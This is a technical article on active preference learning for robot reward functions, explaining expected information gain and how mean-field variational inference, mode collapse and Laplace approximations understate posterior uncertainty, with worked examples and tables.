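# Posterior approximations that understate reward uncertainty and cut preference questioning short

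## How a learner decides which preference question to ask next

In active preference learning, a machine works out what a person wants by asking questions of the form "do you prefer A or B?". This suits tasks where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can specify it, such as how a household robot should move around a kitchen. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions (rules that score each option as the person might) and picks the question whose answer should narrow that distribution most. Most practical learners replace the exact distribution with a simpler one, which can be too narrow, putting nearly all its probability on a few similar reward functions when the answers so far leave many others open. The learner then treats the person's reward as settled and attributes any answer it cannot predict to noise. It expects to learn almost nothing from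 further questions, so it stops asking while its estimate is still wrong.

### Rewards, questions and answers

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. How fast should it move, and how far should it stay from obstacles? Users differ. The robot can measure both features of any motion it might make, but it does not know how much weight a given user puts on each. The usual model is a weighted sum:

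R = w₁ · speed + w₂ · distance from obstacles

The unknown numbers w₁ and w₂ are the reward parameters, written together as w. This linear form is still common in robotics. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses it for robot arms that carry coffee cups and kitchen knives past people.

A preference query, or question, shows the user two motions, A and B. The query direction x is the feature values of A minus those of B, and the difference in reward between the motions is w·x, where w is the user's feature weights. Suppose A is one unit faster than B but passes one unit closer to the obstacles, so that x = (1, −1). A user with weights (0.5, 1.5) should prefer B, because w·x = −1. A user with weights (2.5, 3.5) cares far more about both features, but w·x is again −1, so the answer to this question can't distinguish the two users. Each question measures w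 along only one direction, so the learner has to combine questions with different directions to determine w.

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the learner needs a probability for each answer. Two models are standard:

- logistic, or Bradley–Terry: P(A | x, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))
- probit: P(A | x, w) = Φ(w·x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian

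The probit model follows if the user judges the reward of each motion with a Gaussian error and picks whichever seems better. For the user with weights (0.5, 1.5), the logistic model gives A a 27% chance of being picked and the probit model gives it 16%. Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compare the two curves and find that they are very similar near w·x = 0 and differ mainly in the tails. If B is better by four units, the logistic model still gives A a 1.8% chance, while the probit model gives it 0.003%, so a single careless answer shifts a probit learner's estimate of the weights much further.

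The worked examples from here on use the probit model with unit noise, which is fixed and known to the learner. Fixing the noise loses no generality, because doubling all the weights has the same effect on the answers as halving the noise. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) rescale the reward this way in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Assuming the learner knows the noise is a stronger assumption, since a real learner has to guess or estimate how erratic its user is.

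### The distribution over reward parameters

Before the first question the learner has a prior p(w), often a Gaussian centred on zero. Write yᵢ = +1 if the user chose A in question i and −1 if the user chose B, and let D stand for all n answers so far. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over w in the light of the answers:

p(w | D) = p(w) · Φ(y₁ w·x₁) · Φ(y₂ w·x₂) · … · Φ(yₙ w·xₙ) / Z

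The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe the product as a Gaussian from which each answer softly cuts away the half of the space inconsistent with it. After several such cuts, a round Gaussian becomes lopsided and is no longer Gaussian. Z is an integral over that shape and has no elementary formula.

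"No closed form" is slightly too strong for the probit model. Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, proved that a Gaussian prior and probit answers give a unified skew-normal posterior. In the smallest case, with one parameter, a standard Gaussian prior and one answer in favour of A at x = 1, the posterior density is 2φ(w)Φ(w), where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution function. Its peak is at about 0.51 and its mean at about 0.56, so the posterior is already skewed after one answer, and the skew increases with x. With n answers, the formula contains the cumulative distribution function of an n-dimensional Gaussian, which becomes slow to compute as n grows. Durante puts the practical limit at a few hundred observations. Preference learners usually work well below that; Merker and colleagues asked each participant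 10 questions per task. Exact sampling is therefore practical for a linear reward with probit answers and a Gaussian prior, though few learners use it. The logistic model has no comparable formula.

This posterior is lopsided but has only one peak. Its logarithm is, up to a constant, the sum of the log prior and the log probability of each answer. The log of a Gaussian prior is a quadratic that curves downward everywhere. Under either model, the log probability of an answer never curves upward as a function of w·x, and because w·x is linear in w, the same is true as a function of w. The sum therefore curves downward everywhere, so the posterior is log-concave. The same argument covers a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most one, a frequent choice in robotics, within the region that the prior allows. Because there is only one peak, overconfidence in the basic linear model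 cannot be explained by the common diagnosis that the approximation fits one peak and leaves out another.

Several peaks appear when a step in that argument fails. In a neural reward model, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) explains that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so both arrangements have the same posterior density if the prior treats the neurons alike. A layer of 16 neurons has about 20 trillion orderings, and a peak for one ordering recurs for the others. Regions of low probability can separate the peaks, and sampling algorithms may fail to cross them in a reasonable time. Peaks of this kind matter less than their number suggests because they all represent the same reward function, and missing a peak harms the learner only when it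 represents a different one.

A mixture of annotators can give the posterior several peaks, and an approximation that misses some of them understates the uncertainty. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the second shelf holds cooked meals and the third is for toys, and people disagree about which to use. The paper's model gives each annotator a separate weight vector and doesn't assume it is known who gave which answer. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over annotators, and the logarithm of an average need not be concave. Pairwise questions may not separate the groups. If half the people have weights w and the other half −w, every pairwise question splits them evenly, as if a single person with no preferences were answering. Myers and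 colleagues therefore use rankings, relying on a theorem that guarantees two groups can be told apart from rankings of six options. A learner that ignores the mixture and fits one w to everybody's answers still gets a single-peaked posterior, centred on a compromise that may suit nobody.

### What a question is worth

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is how many bits its answer should, on average, remove from the entropy of the distribution over w. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. A question with two possible answers has an EIG of at most one bit.

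Followed literally, this definition is very expensive. The learner would have to compute a new posterior for each possible answer to each candidate question, and in their simulations Bıyık and colleagues searched a pool of 500,000 candidates, which would mean a million posteriors for a single choice. Houlsby and colleagues avoid the cost by exploiting a symmetry: the information that the answer carries about w equals the information that w carries about the answer. In that form,

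EIG(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over p(w | D) of H[y | x, w]

where H is entropy and y is the answer. H[y | x, D] is the entropy of the answer as the learner predicts it, with all the uncertainty about w included. The quantity after the minus sign is the entropy that would remain if the learner knew w exactly, averaged over the values that w might have. It measures the person's own noise. The difference is the part of the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the reward, and only that part can teach the learner anything.

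The subtraction matters because it gives no value to a question that compares two identical motions. In that case x = 0 and every w predicts an even split, so both entropies equal one bit and the EIG is zero. An older criterion, volume removal, lacks this correction for noise, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options is among its best possible choices. It can also choose questions that are nearly as bad, such as whether the user prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second when speeds range from 0 to 10. In their user studies, with 15 participants in simulation and 12 with a physical robot, people rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier than those chosen by volume removal.

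The size of x matters for the same reason. For one reward parameter with a standard Gaussian prior, a question with x = 1 has two equally likely predicted answers, so the predicted answer has an entropy of one bit. The average noise entropy is 1/(2 ln 2), about 0.72 bits, which leaves an EIG of 0.28 bits. With x = 3, the options differ three times as much, so most people would answer clearly one way or the other, and the EIG rises to about 0.67 bits.

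With more parameters and a lopsided posterior, the learner estimates the averages from samples. It draws M values w₁, …, w_M from the posterior, computes for each the probability pₘ that the user picks A, and takes

EIG(x) ≈ h(average of the pₘ) − average of the h(pₘ)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way answer. For two options this is the estimator of Bıyık and colleagues in rearranged form. If half the samples give A a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the estimate is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If all of them give 90%, it is zero. The score thus measures disagreement among the samples, and a set of samples that lie too close together disagrees about nothing.

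### The loop, and where the approximation enters

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write out the whole procedure as an algorithm. With the approximation as an explicit step, it runs as follows:

1. Approximate the posterior, either by a simple distribution q or by a set of samples.
2. Compute the EIG of each candidate question under that approximation.
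3. Ask the question with the highest EIG, after subtracting any cost for the user's time.
4. Update the distribution with the user's answer by Bayes' rule.
5. Score the questions again, and stop if no question's EIG exceeds its cost, a stopping rule for which the same article gives an optimality proof.

The learner chooses questions greedily, looking only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. The 2019 paper offered a proof that the greedy sequence comes close to the best one. The 2020 article no longer makes that claim for information gain, because the proof needs a property that does not hold when each question depends on earlier answers. Myers and colleagues add that greedy questioning can do far worse than the best sequence in contrived cases. The fair standard for an approximate learner is therefore the same greedy method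 with the exact posterior, although that method is itself imperfect.

Systems differ most in how they carry out the approximation. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sorts the methods into four families. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian at the posterior's peak. Expectation propagation fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances one answer at a time. Variational methods search for the q that minimises a divergence from the posterior, usually the reverse KL divergence. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples using only the numerator of Bayes' rule, so it doesn't need Z. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which matches users with language models, uses the Laplace approximation with probit answers. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) lists Laplace and sampling as the options for tuning controllers,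 and *DT-PBO* (2025) lists both along with expectation propagation. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies the EIG rule to neural reward models, where the score still requires samples from the posterior over the network's parameters.

The approximation affects every later step, whichever family the learner uses. The learner computes both entropies in the EIG by averaging over w, using q instead of the exact posterior. Houlsby and colleagues mark these two substitutions in their derivation. They also point out that an older method, the informative vector machine, adds another approximation because it scores a question by the entropy of the approximate posterior that would follow the answer. Their own score instead applies the exact answer probabilities to the current q.

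The shape of the distribution then affects which question the learner asks. Merker and colleagues made deliberate use of this. They first inferred rewards from demonstrations in which a simulated teacher had neglected some features, and then flattened the distribution over the weights of those features. The EIG rule then selected questions about the neglected features without further instruction, and after five questions the learner's reward score was 13.0% higher than that of the standard method. When they replaced the sampled distribution from the demonstrations with a Gaussian fitted to the samples, and changed nothing else, performance fell below that of the standard method. The Gaussian had the same mean and covariance as the samples, so the loss came from discarding the distribution's finer shape, not from too small an overall spread.

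A learner with the exact posterior gets the same result whether it multiplies the previous posterior by the newest answer's probability or starts again from the prior with all the answers. With an approximate posterior, the two methods can give different results, because a learner that builds on its previous approximation also carries forward the errors in it.

The stopping rule compares the cost of a question with its expected information gain (EIG), which is computed from the same approximate posterior q. If q is too narrow, the learner cannot detect this when deciding whether to stop, because no step in the loop tests q against anything else.

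## Why variational inference with the reverse KL divergence understates variance

Variational inference usually approximates the exact posterior p by choosing, from a family of simple distributions such as Gaussians, the q that minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p). This q is usually narrower than p.

Minimising the reverse KL divergence can understate variance through two different errors, both commonly described as mode-seeking. If the approximation q treats the reward parameters as independent when the posterior correlates them, minimising the divergence makes their variances too small. If q has one peak and the posterior has several, the best q may cover only one of them. The basic linear reward model has a single-peaked posterior, so the main risk there is ignoring correlations, and a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix avoids most of this error.

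### The evidence lower bound

The reverse KL divergence averages the difference between two log densities:

KL(q‖p) = average over q of [ln q(w) − ln p(w | D)]

It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The formula seems to need the exact posterior, including the constant Z that makes Bayes' rule expensive. Let p̃(w) stand for the prior multiplied by the probabilities of all the answers, which the learner can compute for any w. Then p = p̃/Z, so ln p = ln p̃ − ln Z, and

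KL(q‖p) = ln Z − ELBO(q)

ELBO(q) = average over q of [ln p̃(w) − ln q(w)]

Z does not depend on q, so the q with the highest ELBO also has the lowest divergence, and the learner never has to compute Z. Statisticians call Z the evidence because it is the probability the model gave to the answers the person chose. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds ln Z, which is why its full name is the evidence lower bound. An f-divergence averages some function of the ratio between two densities. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* that the reverse KL is the only f-divergence that lets the learner ignore Z in this way. It is therefore the usual choice in large part because it is convenient.

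The ELBO can also be written as

ELBO(q) = average over q of ln P(answers | w) − KL(q‖prior)

The first term favours weights that explain the answers, and the second keeps q near the prior. Both take little compute for a preference learner. If q is Gaussian, then w·x is Gaussian too, so each answer contributes a one-dimensional integral, however many features the reward has.

### What the divergence penalises

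Because the average is over q, leaving out a region where the exact posterior p has some probability adds much less to the divergence than putting the same amount of probability where p has almost none. Suppose p puts 5% of its probability in some outlying region. If q puts nothing there and has the same shape as p everywhere else, the divergence is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. If instead q puts 5% of its probability in the region and p puts only 0.001% there, the region contributes 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.00001) = 0.43 nats and the rest of the space contributes −0.05. The total is 0.38 nats, more than seven times the divergence in the first case.

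The gap between the penalties for omitting probability and misplacing it widens in more extreme cases. Leaving out a region that holds a share r of the posterior adds −ln(1 − r) nats to the divergence, which is only 0.69 nats when q omits half the posterior. The penalty for misplaced probability can be far larger because ln(q/p) grows without limit as p approaches zero. A similar imbalance applies to the width of a Gaussian. If p is a standard Gaussian, the divergence is 0.81 nats for a q with the same mean and twice the standard deviation, but 0.32 nats for one with half the standard deviation. When q cannot match p exactly, a narrower approximation therefore usually has a lower divergence than a wider one.

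The divergence equals minus the entropy of q, minus the average of ln p over q. Bach and colleagues point out that for a Gaussian q the second term alone would be smallest for a spike at the highest point of the posterior, which is the MAP estimate. The first term becomes infinite for a spike, so it keeps q from collapsing. Minimising the divergence therefore rewards entropy, and the pull towards a narrow q comes from the average of ln p. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gets the sign wrong when it attributes the light tails of variational fits to a penalty on the entropy of q.

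The forward KL divergence swaps the two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = average over p of [ln p(w | D) − ln q(w)]

The forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), heavily penalises q for missing regions where p has substantial probability, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to a region that p allows. The Gaussian that minimises it has exactly the mean and covariance of p. However, computing it requires an average over the exact posterior p. A learner that could sample from p to compute this average could use those samples to score its questions and would have little need for q. Jerfel and colleagues instead draw samples from q and reweight them by p/q, but the error of that estimate can be arbitrarily large if q misses much of p.

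Both divergences belong to a family with a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the form that Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, use, it is

R_α(p‖q) = 1/(α(α − 1)) · average over q of [(p/q)^α − 1]

The α-divergence approaches the reverse KL divergence as α approaches 0 and the forward KL divergence as α approaches 1. Values in between penalise an approximation for missing posterior mass more than reverse KL does and less than forward KL does.

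### Lost correlation

A mean-field approximation needs one variance per parameter, whereas a full Gaussian over 100 parameters needs 5,050 variances and covariances. Leaving out the covariances is a serious problem in preference learning because the questions create correlations between the weights. The answer to a question with x = (1, −1), which trades speed against distance from obstacles, depends only on w₁ − w₂. After many such questions, the learner knows the difference between the weights well but their sum hardly at all, so if w₁ is high, w₂ must be high too.

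Suppose the prior gave each weight a variance of 1.9, and the questions have cut the variance along the direction (1, −1) to 0.1. Along (1, 1), which no question has tested, the variance is still 1.9. If the posterior is roughly Gaussian, each weight now has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9.

The best mean-field Gaussian for such a posterior has a simple formula. Let p be a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and let q be a Gaussian with independent parameters and variances v₁, v₂, and so on. The best q has the same mean as p. With the means matched,

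KL(q‖p) = ½ · sum over i of [vᵢ (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − ln vᵢ] + a constant

Setting the derivative with respect to vᵢ to zero gives (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − 1/vᵢ = 0, so

vᵢ = 1 / (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Each mean-field variance is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix. For two weights with unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, that entry is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so the mean-field variance is 0.19 and the standard deviation of each weight falls from 1 to 0.44.

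The figure 0.19 is the variance w₁ would have if the learner knew w₂ exactly. The true variance of w₁ is this 0.19 plus the 0.81 that comes from not knowing w₂. Mean-field inference keeps only the first part, as if every other weight were known. Margossian and colleagues use this fact to explain why the mean-field variance is never too large when p is Gaussian. Adding more parameters makes the shortfall slightly worse. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, each variance falls to 11% of its true value with ten parameters and approaches 10% as their number grows.

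Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, proved that for a Gaussian posterior the mean-field fit also has too little entropy. But the entropy can be nearly right when the variances are badly wrong. They split the entropy gap into two parts:

H(p) − H(q) = ½ ln |S| − ½ ln (1/|C|)

S is a diagonal matrix that holds the ratio of the true variance to the mean-field variance for each parameter, C is the correlation matrix, and the bars denote determinants. The first term, shrinkage, is the entropy q loses because its variances are too small. The second, which they call delinkage, is the entropy q gains by dropping the correlations, since correlated parameters have less entropy than independent ones with the same variances. In the example with two weights, the shrinkage term is 1.66 nats and the delinkage term is 0.83, so the entropy of q is 0.83 nats too low.

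With many parameters, the two terms can almost cancel. Margossian and Saul proved that if all pairs have the same positive correlation, the entropy gap per parameter goes to zero as the number of parameters grows, although every variance stays too small by a constant factor. At a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give a gap of 0.42 nats per parameter with two parameters, 0.17 with ten and 0.03 with a hundred. For a Gaussian posterior, this gap equals KL(q‖p), the quantity that the fit minimises. The divergence per parameter can therefore be very small even when the variances are a tenth of what they should be, so a good ELBO is poor evidence that the learner's uncertainty is right. The cancellation depends on the pattern of correlations, however. The entropy gap was large when Margossian and Saul made the correlation between two parameters decay with the distance between them, as in a Gaussian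 process.

Using another divergence can change which quantities are wrong, but it cannot remove the error. Margossian and colleagues proved that a distribution q with independent parameters, however the learner chooses it, can match at most one of three properties of a correlated posterior: its variances, its precisions (the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹) or the determinant of its covariance matrix, which for a Gaussian fixes the entropy. For Gaussians, they also proved that the fitted variances rise steadily as α goes from 0 to 1. With two weights at a correlation of 0.9, their equations give the following values.

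| Distribution | Variance of each weight | Variance along (1, 1) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 1.90 | correct |
| Mean-field, reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.83 nats too low |
| Mean-field, α = ½ | 0.44 | 0.44 | correct |
| Mean-field, forward KL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 nats too high |

The forward KL fit gets the variance of each weight right, but it has only about half the correct variance along (1, 1), the direction the questions have left open, and too much along the direction they have covered. Independent Gaussians with equal variances have circular contours, which cannot match a long, thin ellipse. A preference learner needs the variance of w·x for whichever question it is considering, so correct variances for the individual weights are not enough.

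Score-based divergences, which compare the slopes of the two log densities, can give even smaller variances than reverse KL. The reverse score-based divergence gives a variance of 0.105 in this example, and Margossian and colleagues show that for other Gaussian posteriors it can shrink some variances to zero.

The formulas so far assume a Gaussian posterior, and they hold only partly without that assumption. Margossian and Saul fitted mean-field Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics and to an artificial mixture of two well-separated Gaussians. For the five posteriors, they took the true variances from long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The fit to a model of school test data overestimated some individual variances, but all six fits underestimated variance on average. For the five applied posteriors, the average shrinkage was close to what the Gaussian formula predicts. For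 the mixture, it was much greater than predicted because the fit covered only one of the two peaks.

### Missed peaks

Take a posterior with two equal peaks that are far apart. A q that matches one of them and ignores the other leaves out half the probability, so by the rule above it costs −ln 0.5 = ln 2, which is 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. The distance between the peaks makes no difference to this figure. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, give the general form for two peaks that do not overlap:

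KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖the chosen peak) − ln(weight of the chosen peak)

Stretching q over both peaks puts probability in the empty space between them, which raises the reverse KL divergence. For two peaks with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 20 apart, the best Gaussian centred midway has a divergence of about 16 nats. Minimising the divergence therefore gives a q that covers only one peak, and its variance is about 1, while the posterior's is 101.

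More answers do not necessarily solve this. Lu, Stuart and Weber (2016), in *Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on R^d*, studied the best single Gaussian approximation to a posterior as the posterior concentrates more tightly around its peaks. The divergence goes to zero if there is one peak, but if several equally high peaks persist, it approaches −ln(weight of the chosen peak).

If the peaks have unequal weights, the fit amplifies the difference. Suppose one holds 60% of the probability and the other 40%, and q can match either equally well. The reverse KL divergence is 0.51 nats if q fits the larger peak and 0.92 if it fits the smaller, so the best q covers the larger peak and gives the other almost nothing. Sheng and colleagues describe this as a phase transition, in which the whole approximation jumps from one peak to the other as the weight of a peak passes a threshold.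 The threshold is one half if the parameters are independent within each peak. Near it, a single answer that moves the weights from 51–49 to 49–51 could change which reward the learner believes in. At exactly one half both solutions are equally good, and in their numerical example the starting point of the optimisation determined which peak the approximation fitted.

When the peaks are closer together, a Gaussian fit spreads over both. Margossian and Saul (2024) show both cases in *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families*, using two equal peaks of standard deviation 1. When the centres are 2 apart, the best position for q is midway between them. When they are 20 apart, the midpoint is worse than any nearby position, and the best q lies on one of the peaks.

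In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) tested how far apart two peaks must be for q to stay on one of them. They started each optimisation on one peak, which should favour staying there, but q still moved to the midpoint unless the centres were about 5 standard deviations apart or more. The reverse KL divergences roughly explain why. At a separation of 5, the divergence is about 0.5 nats for a Gaussian stretched over both peaks, less than the 0.69 for a Gaussian covering one. At a separation of 6, the divergence for the stretched Gaussian is about 0.8.

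Gelberg and colleagues add that fits lying between two peaks are wider than either peak and so may overstate uncertainty. This concern applies if both peaks represent the same reward function, as when two neurons swap places in a network. If the peaks represent different reward functions, the fit should be compared with the whole posterior, and it is still too narrow. When the peaks are 5 apart, the fit's standard deviation is about 2.4, compared with 2.7 for the posterior.

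The factors of a mean-field approximation q need not be Gaussian, and each may have several peaks. If two separate peaks of the posterior differ in only one parameter, the factor for that parameter can have two peaks and q keeps both. Sheng and colleagues proved that q must drop one of them if they are well separated in two or more parameters. Suppose one peak has both weights low and the other has both high. To keep both peaks, q would have to let each weight be low or high independently. It would then also give probability to the combinations low–high and high–low, where the posterior has almost none, and the reverse KL divergence penalises that heavily. In their example with peaks centred at (−m, −m) and (m, m), the collapse onto one peak is pronounced at m = 3. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the two peaks differ in only one coordinate and a product of independent distributions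 can represent both exactly, so the collapse in this example depends on the choice of axes as well as the divergence.

Forward KL does not drop peaks, but it has another drawback. In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to map a dataset directly to an approximate posterior, using either divergence. Forward KL is practical here because the training data are simulated. Drawing parameters from the prior and then generating data from them provides the samples needed for the average.

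One of their tasks was to find the centres of two clusters of points. With a Gaussian q, networks trained with forward KL had a prediction error of 2.4 to 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for reverse KL and 5.0 for random guessing. Forward KL probably did worse because swapping the names of the two clusters gives the posterior a second, equivalent peak, and a Gaussian that covers both peaks also covers many parameter values in between that fit the data badly. When Mittal and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a normalising flow, a neural network that can produce far more complicated shapes, the forward KL error fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. On a task with a simple Gaussian posterior, the two divergences gave almost the same error.

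These scores measure prediction, so a q that drops an equivalent peak scores just as well. If the dropped peak represents a different reward function, a preference learner that relies on q has no reason to ask a question that would distinguish that function from the one q keeps.

### Full-covariance Gaussians on a single-peaked posterior

Neither error applies in full when the posterior has one peak and q is a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. Bach and colleagues derive the conditions that the best such Gaussian must satisfy: its inverse covariance matrix equals the curvature of −ln p, averaged over q. For a linear reward with probit answers and a prior whose covariance matrix is Σ₀, this gives

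Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹ + c₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + cₙxₙxₙᵀ

where each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Every answer adds precision along its own query direction and nowhere else. If the prior has the same variance in all directions, a direction at right angles to every question so far keeps exactly its prior variance, as it does in the exact posterior. In the example with two weights, the variance along (1, 1) stays at 1.9, where the mean-field fit has 0.19.

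Along the directions that the questions have covered, some error remains because the exact posterior is lopsided and a Gaussian is symmetric. The size of the error depends on how informative the answers are. In the earlier example with one parameter and one answer in favour of A at x = 1, the exact posterior has a variance of 0.682. The best Gaussian under reverse KL has the same mean to three decimal places and a variance of 0.676, less than 1% too low. For x = 3, the exact mean and variance are 0.757 and 0.427, and those of the fitted Gaussian are 0.750 and 0.351. A Gaussian fitted by forward KL would match the exact mean and variance in both cases. The choice of divergence alone therefore lowers the variance by up to 18% in these two examples, whereas the mean-field restriction lowered it by 81% in the example with two correlated weights.

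Margossian and Saul (2024) prove that variational inference with a Gaussian q recovers the exact mean of a log-concave posterior if the posterior is symmetric about a point. This holds even for a mean-field q, which can therefore have the correct mean but a variance that is far too small. If the posterior is also elliptical, meaning that its contours are ellipses of the same shape, a q with full covariance also recovers the exact correlations. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) derives both results from a more general theorem about symmetric distributions.

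Preference posteriors are often asymmetric while the learner is still choosing its questions. Margossian and Saul illustrate this with Bayesian logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of preference answers. With no observations the posterior is the symmetric prior, and with 128 it is very nearly symmetric. In both cases the variational mean agreed with the mean from long sampling runs. With 4 observations the posterior was clearly lopsided, and the variational mean was off. A learner that asks each person about ten questions falls between 0 and 128 observations, where an exact result is not guaranteed.

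For a linear reward with few features, a mean-field approximation saves almost no computation. With ten features, a full covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries, which the learner can easily fit. The mean-field restriction is much harder to avoid in a neural reward model, where a full covariance matrix for 10,000 parameters has about 50 million distinct entries.

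## Where Laplace approximations and point estimates go wrong

The Laplace approximation also replaces the posterior with a full-covariance Gaussian, but it centres the Gaussian on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there, regardless of where the rest of the probability lies. Preference answers often produce a posterior whose peak is far from its mean. The approximation can then understate uncertainty about the reward parameters while overstating uncertainty about the person's next answer. A MAP estimate keeps only the peak, so the expected information gain (EIG) of every question is exactly zero.

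### The Laplace algorithm for preference answers

Take a linear reward, probit answers and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance Σ₀. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

ln p̃(w) = −½ wᵀΣ₀⁻¹w + ln Φ(z₁) + … + ln Φ(zₙ), with zᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ

Here zᵢ is the margin by which the weights w favour the option that the person chose in question i. It is negative if the weights favour the rejected option. Write r(z) for the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z). The algorithm runs as follows:

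1. Start at w = 0 and compute the slope of the log posterior, −Σ₀⁻¹w + r(z₁)y₁x₁ + … + r(zₙ)yₙxₙ.
2. Compute the curvature that each answer contributes, cᵢ = r(zᵢ)(zᵢ + r(zᵢ)), and add these to the curvature of the prior: Λ = Σ₀⁻¹ + c₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + cₙxₙxₙᵀ.
3. Move w by Λ⁻¹ times the slope, which is one step of Newton's method. Shorten the step if it would lower the log posterior.
4. Repeat until w stops moving. The result is the peak, ŵ.
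5. Compute Λ once more at ŵ and invert it. The approximation is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹.

The posterior has only one peak, so the search cannot end on the wrong one. With a handful of features, the search takes a small fraction of a second, which explains much of the method's popularity.

Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1. An answer that is very likely under the weights at the peak adds almost no curvature, since cᵢ falls from 0.64 at a margin of 0 to 0.013 at a margin of 3. A surprising answer, with a margin of −3, adds 0.93. Under the logistic model, cᵢ is instead p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen option, so it is at most 1/4.

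The Gaussian that minimizes reverse KL has a covariance of the same form as Laplace's, but it averages each cᵢ over q, while Laplace evaluates cᵢ only at the peak. Laplace's errors therefore also lie along the directions that the questions have covered.

### One answer, worked through

Suppose a single weight has the prior N(0, 25), and the person has answered one question, with x = 1, in favour of A. The prior standard deviation of 5 is large compared with the unit noise, so the prior gives a probability of about 74% that this person would give the same reply at least 95% of the time, but both replies are equally likely under it.

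The exact posterior density is 2·N(w; 0, 25)·Φ(w). Kuss and Rasmussen use this case as their one-dimensional example. Φ(w) is close to 0 below −2 and close to 1 above 2, so the answer removes nearly all of the prior's negative half and leaves the positive half almost unchanged. The posterior resembles half a bell curve, with a steep left edge and a long right tail. Its peak is just inside the left edge, where the prior is still high and Φ(w) has nearly reached 1, but most of the probability lies further to the right.

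This distribution is skew-normal, so its mean and variance have exact formulas. With δ = 5/√26, the mean is 5δ√(2/π) = 3.91 and the variance is 25(1 − 2δ²/π) = 9.70.

The Laplace approximation takes its mean from the posterior's peak, where w/25 = r(w). Newton's method, started at 0, reaches the peak at 1.85 in four steps. The curvature there is 0.040 from the prior plus 0.143 from the answer, so the approximate variance is 1/0.183 = 5.47. The mean of 1.85 is less than half the true mean, and the variance is 44% too low. Laplace gives a 21% chance that the weight is negative, compared with the exact 6%, and a 9% chance that it exceeds 5, compared with the exact 32%.

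If the learner repeats the question, the exact probability that the person gives the same answer is ½ + arcsin(25/26)/π = 0.91. Under a Gaussian q with mean m and variance v, the probability is Φ(m/√(1 + v)), which for Laplace is Φ(0.73) = 0.77. The learner is therefore too cautious about the answer, even though its distribution over w is too narrow. A narrower distribution with the right mean would have made the prediction more confident, but here the error in the mean outweighs the error in the width. As a result, Laplace puts the EIG of repeating the question at about twice its true value, so in this case a posterior that is too narrow does not lead to too few questions.

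The error depends heavily on how different the two options were. The next table keeps the prior at N(0, 25) and changes only the size of x in the single question. The last two columns give the chance of getting the same answer if the question is asked again.

| x | Exact mean and variance | Laplace mean and variance | Same answer, exact | Same answer, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.82 and 17.0 | 2.53 and 16.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
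| 1 | 3.91 and 9.70 | 1.85 and 5.47 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 3.99 and 9.09 | 0.34 and 2.02 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

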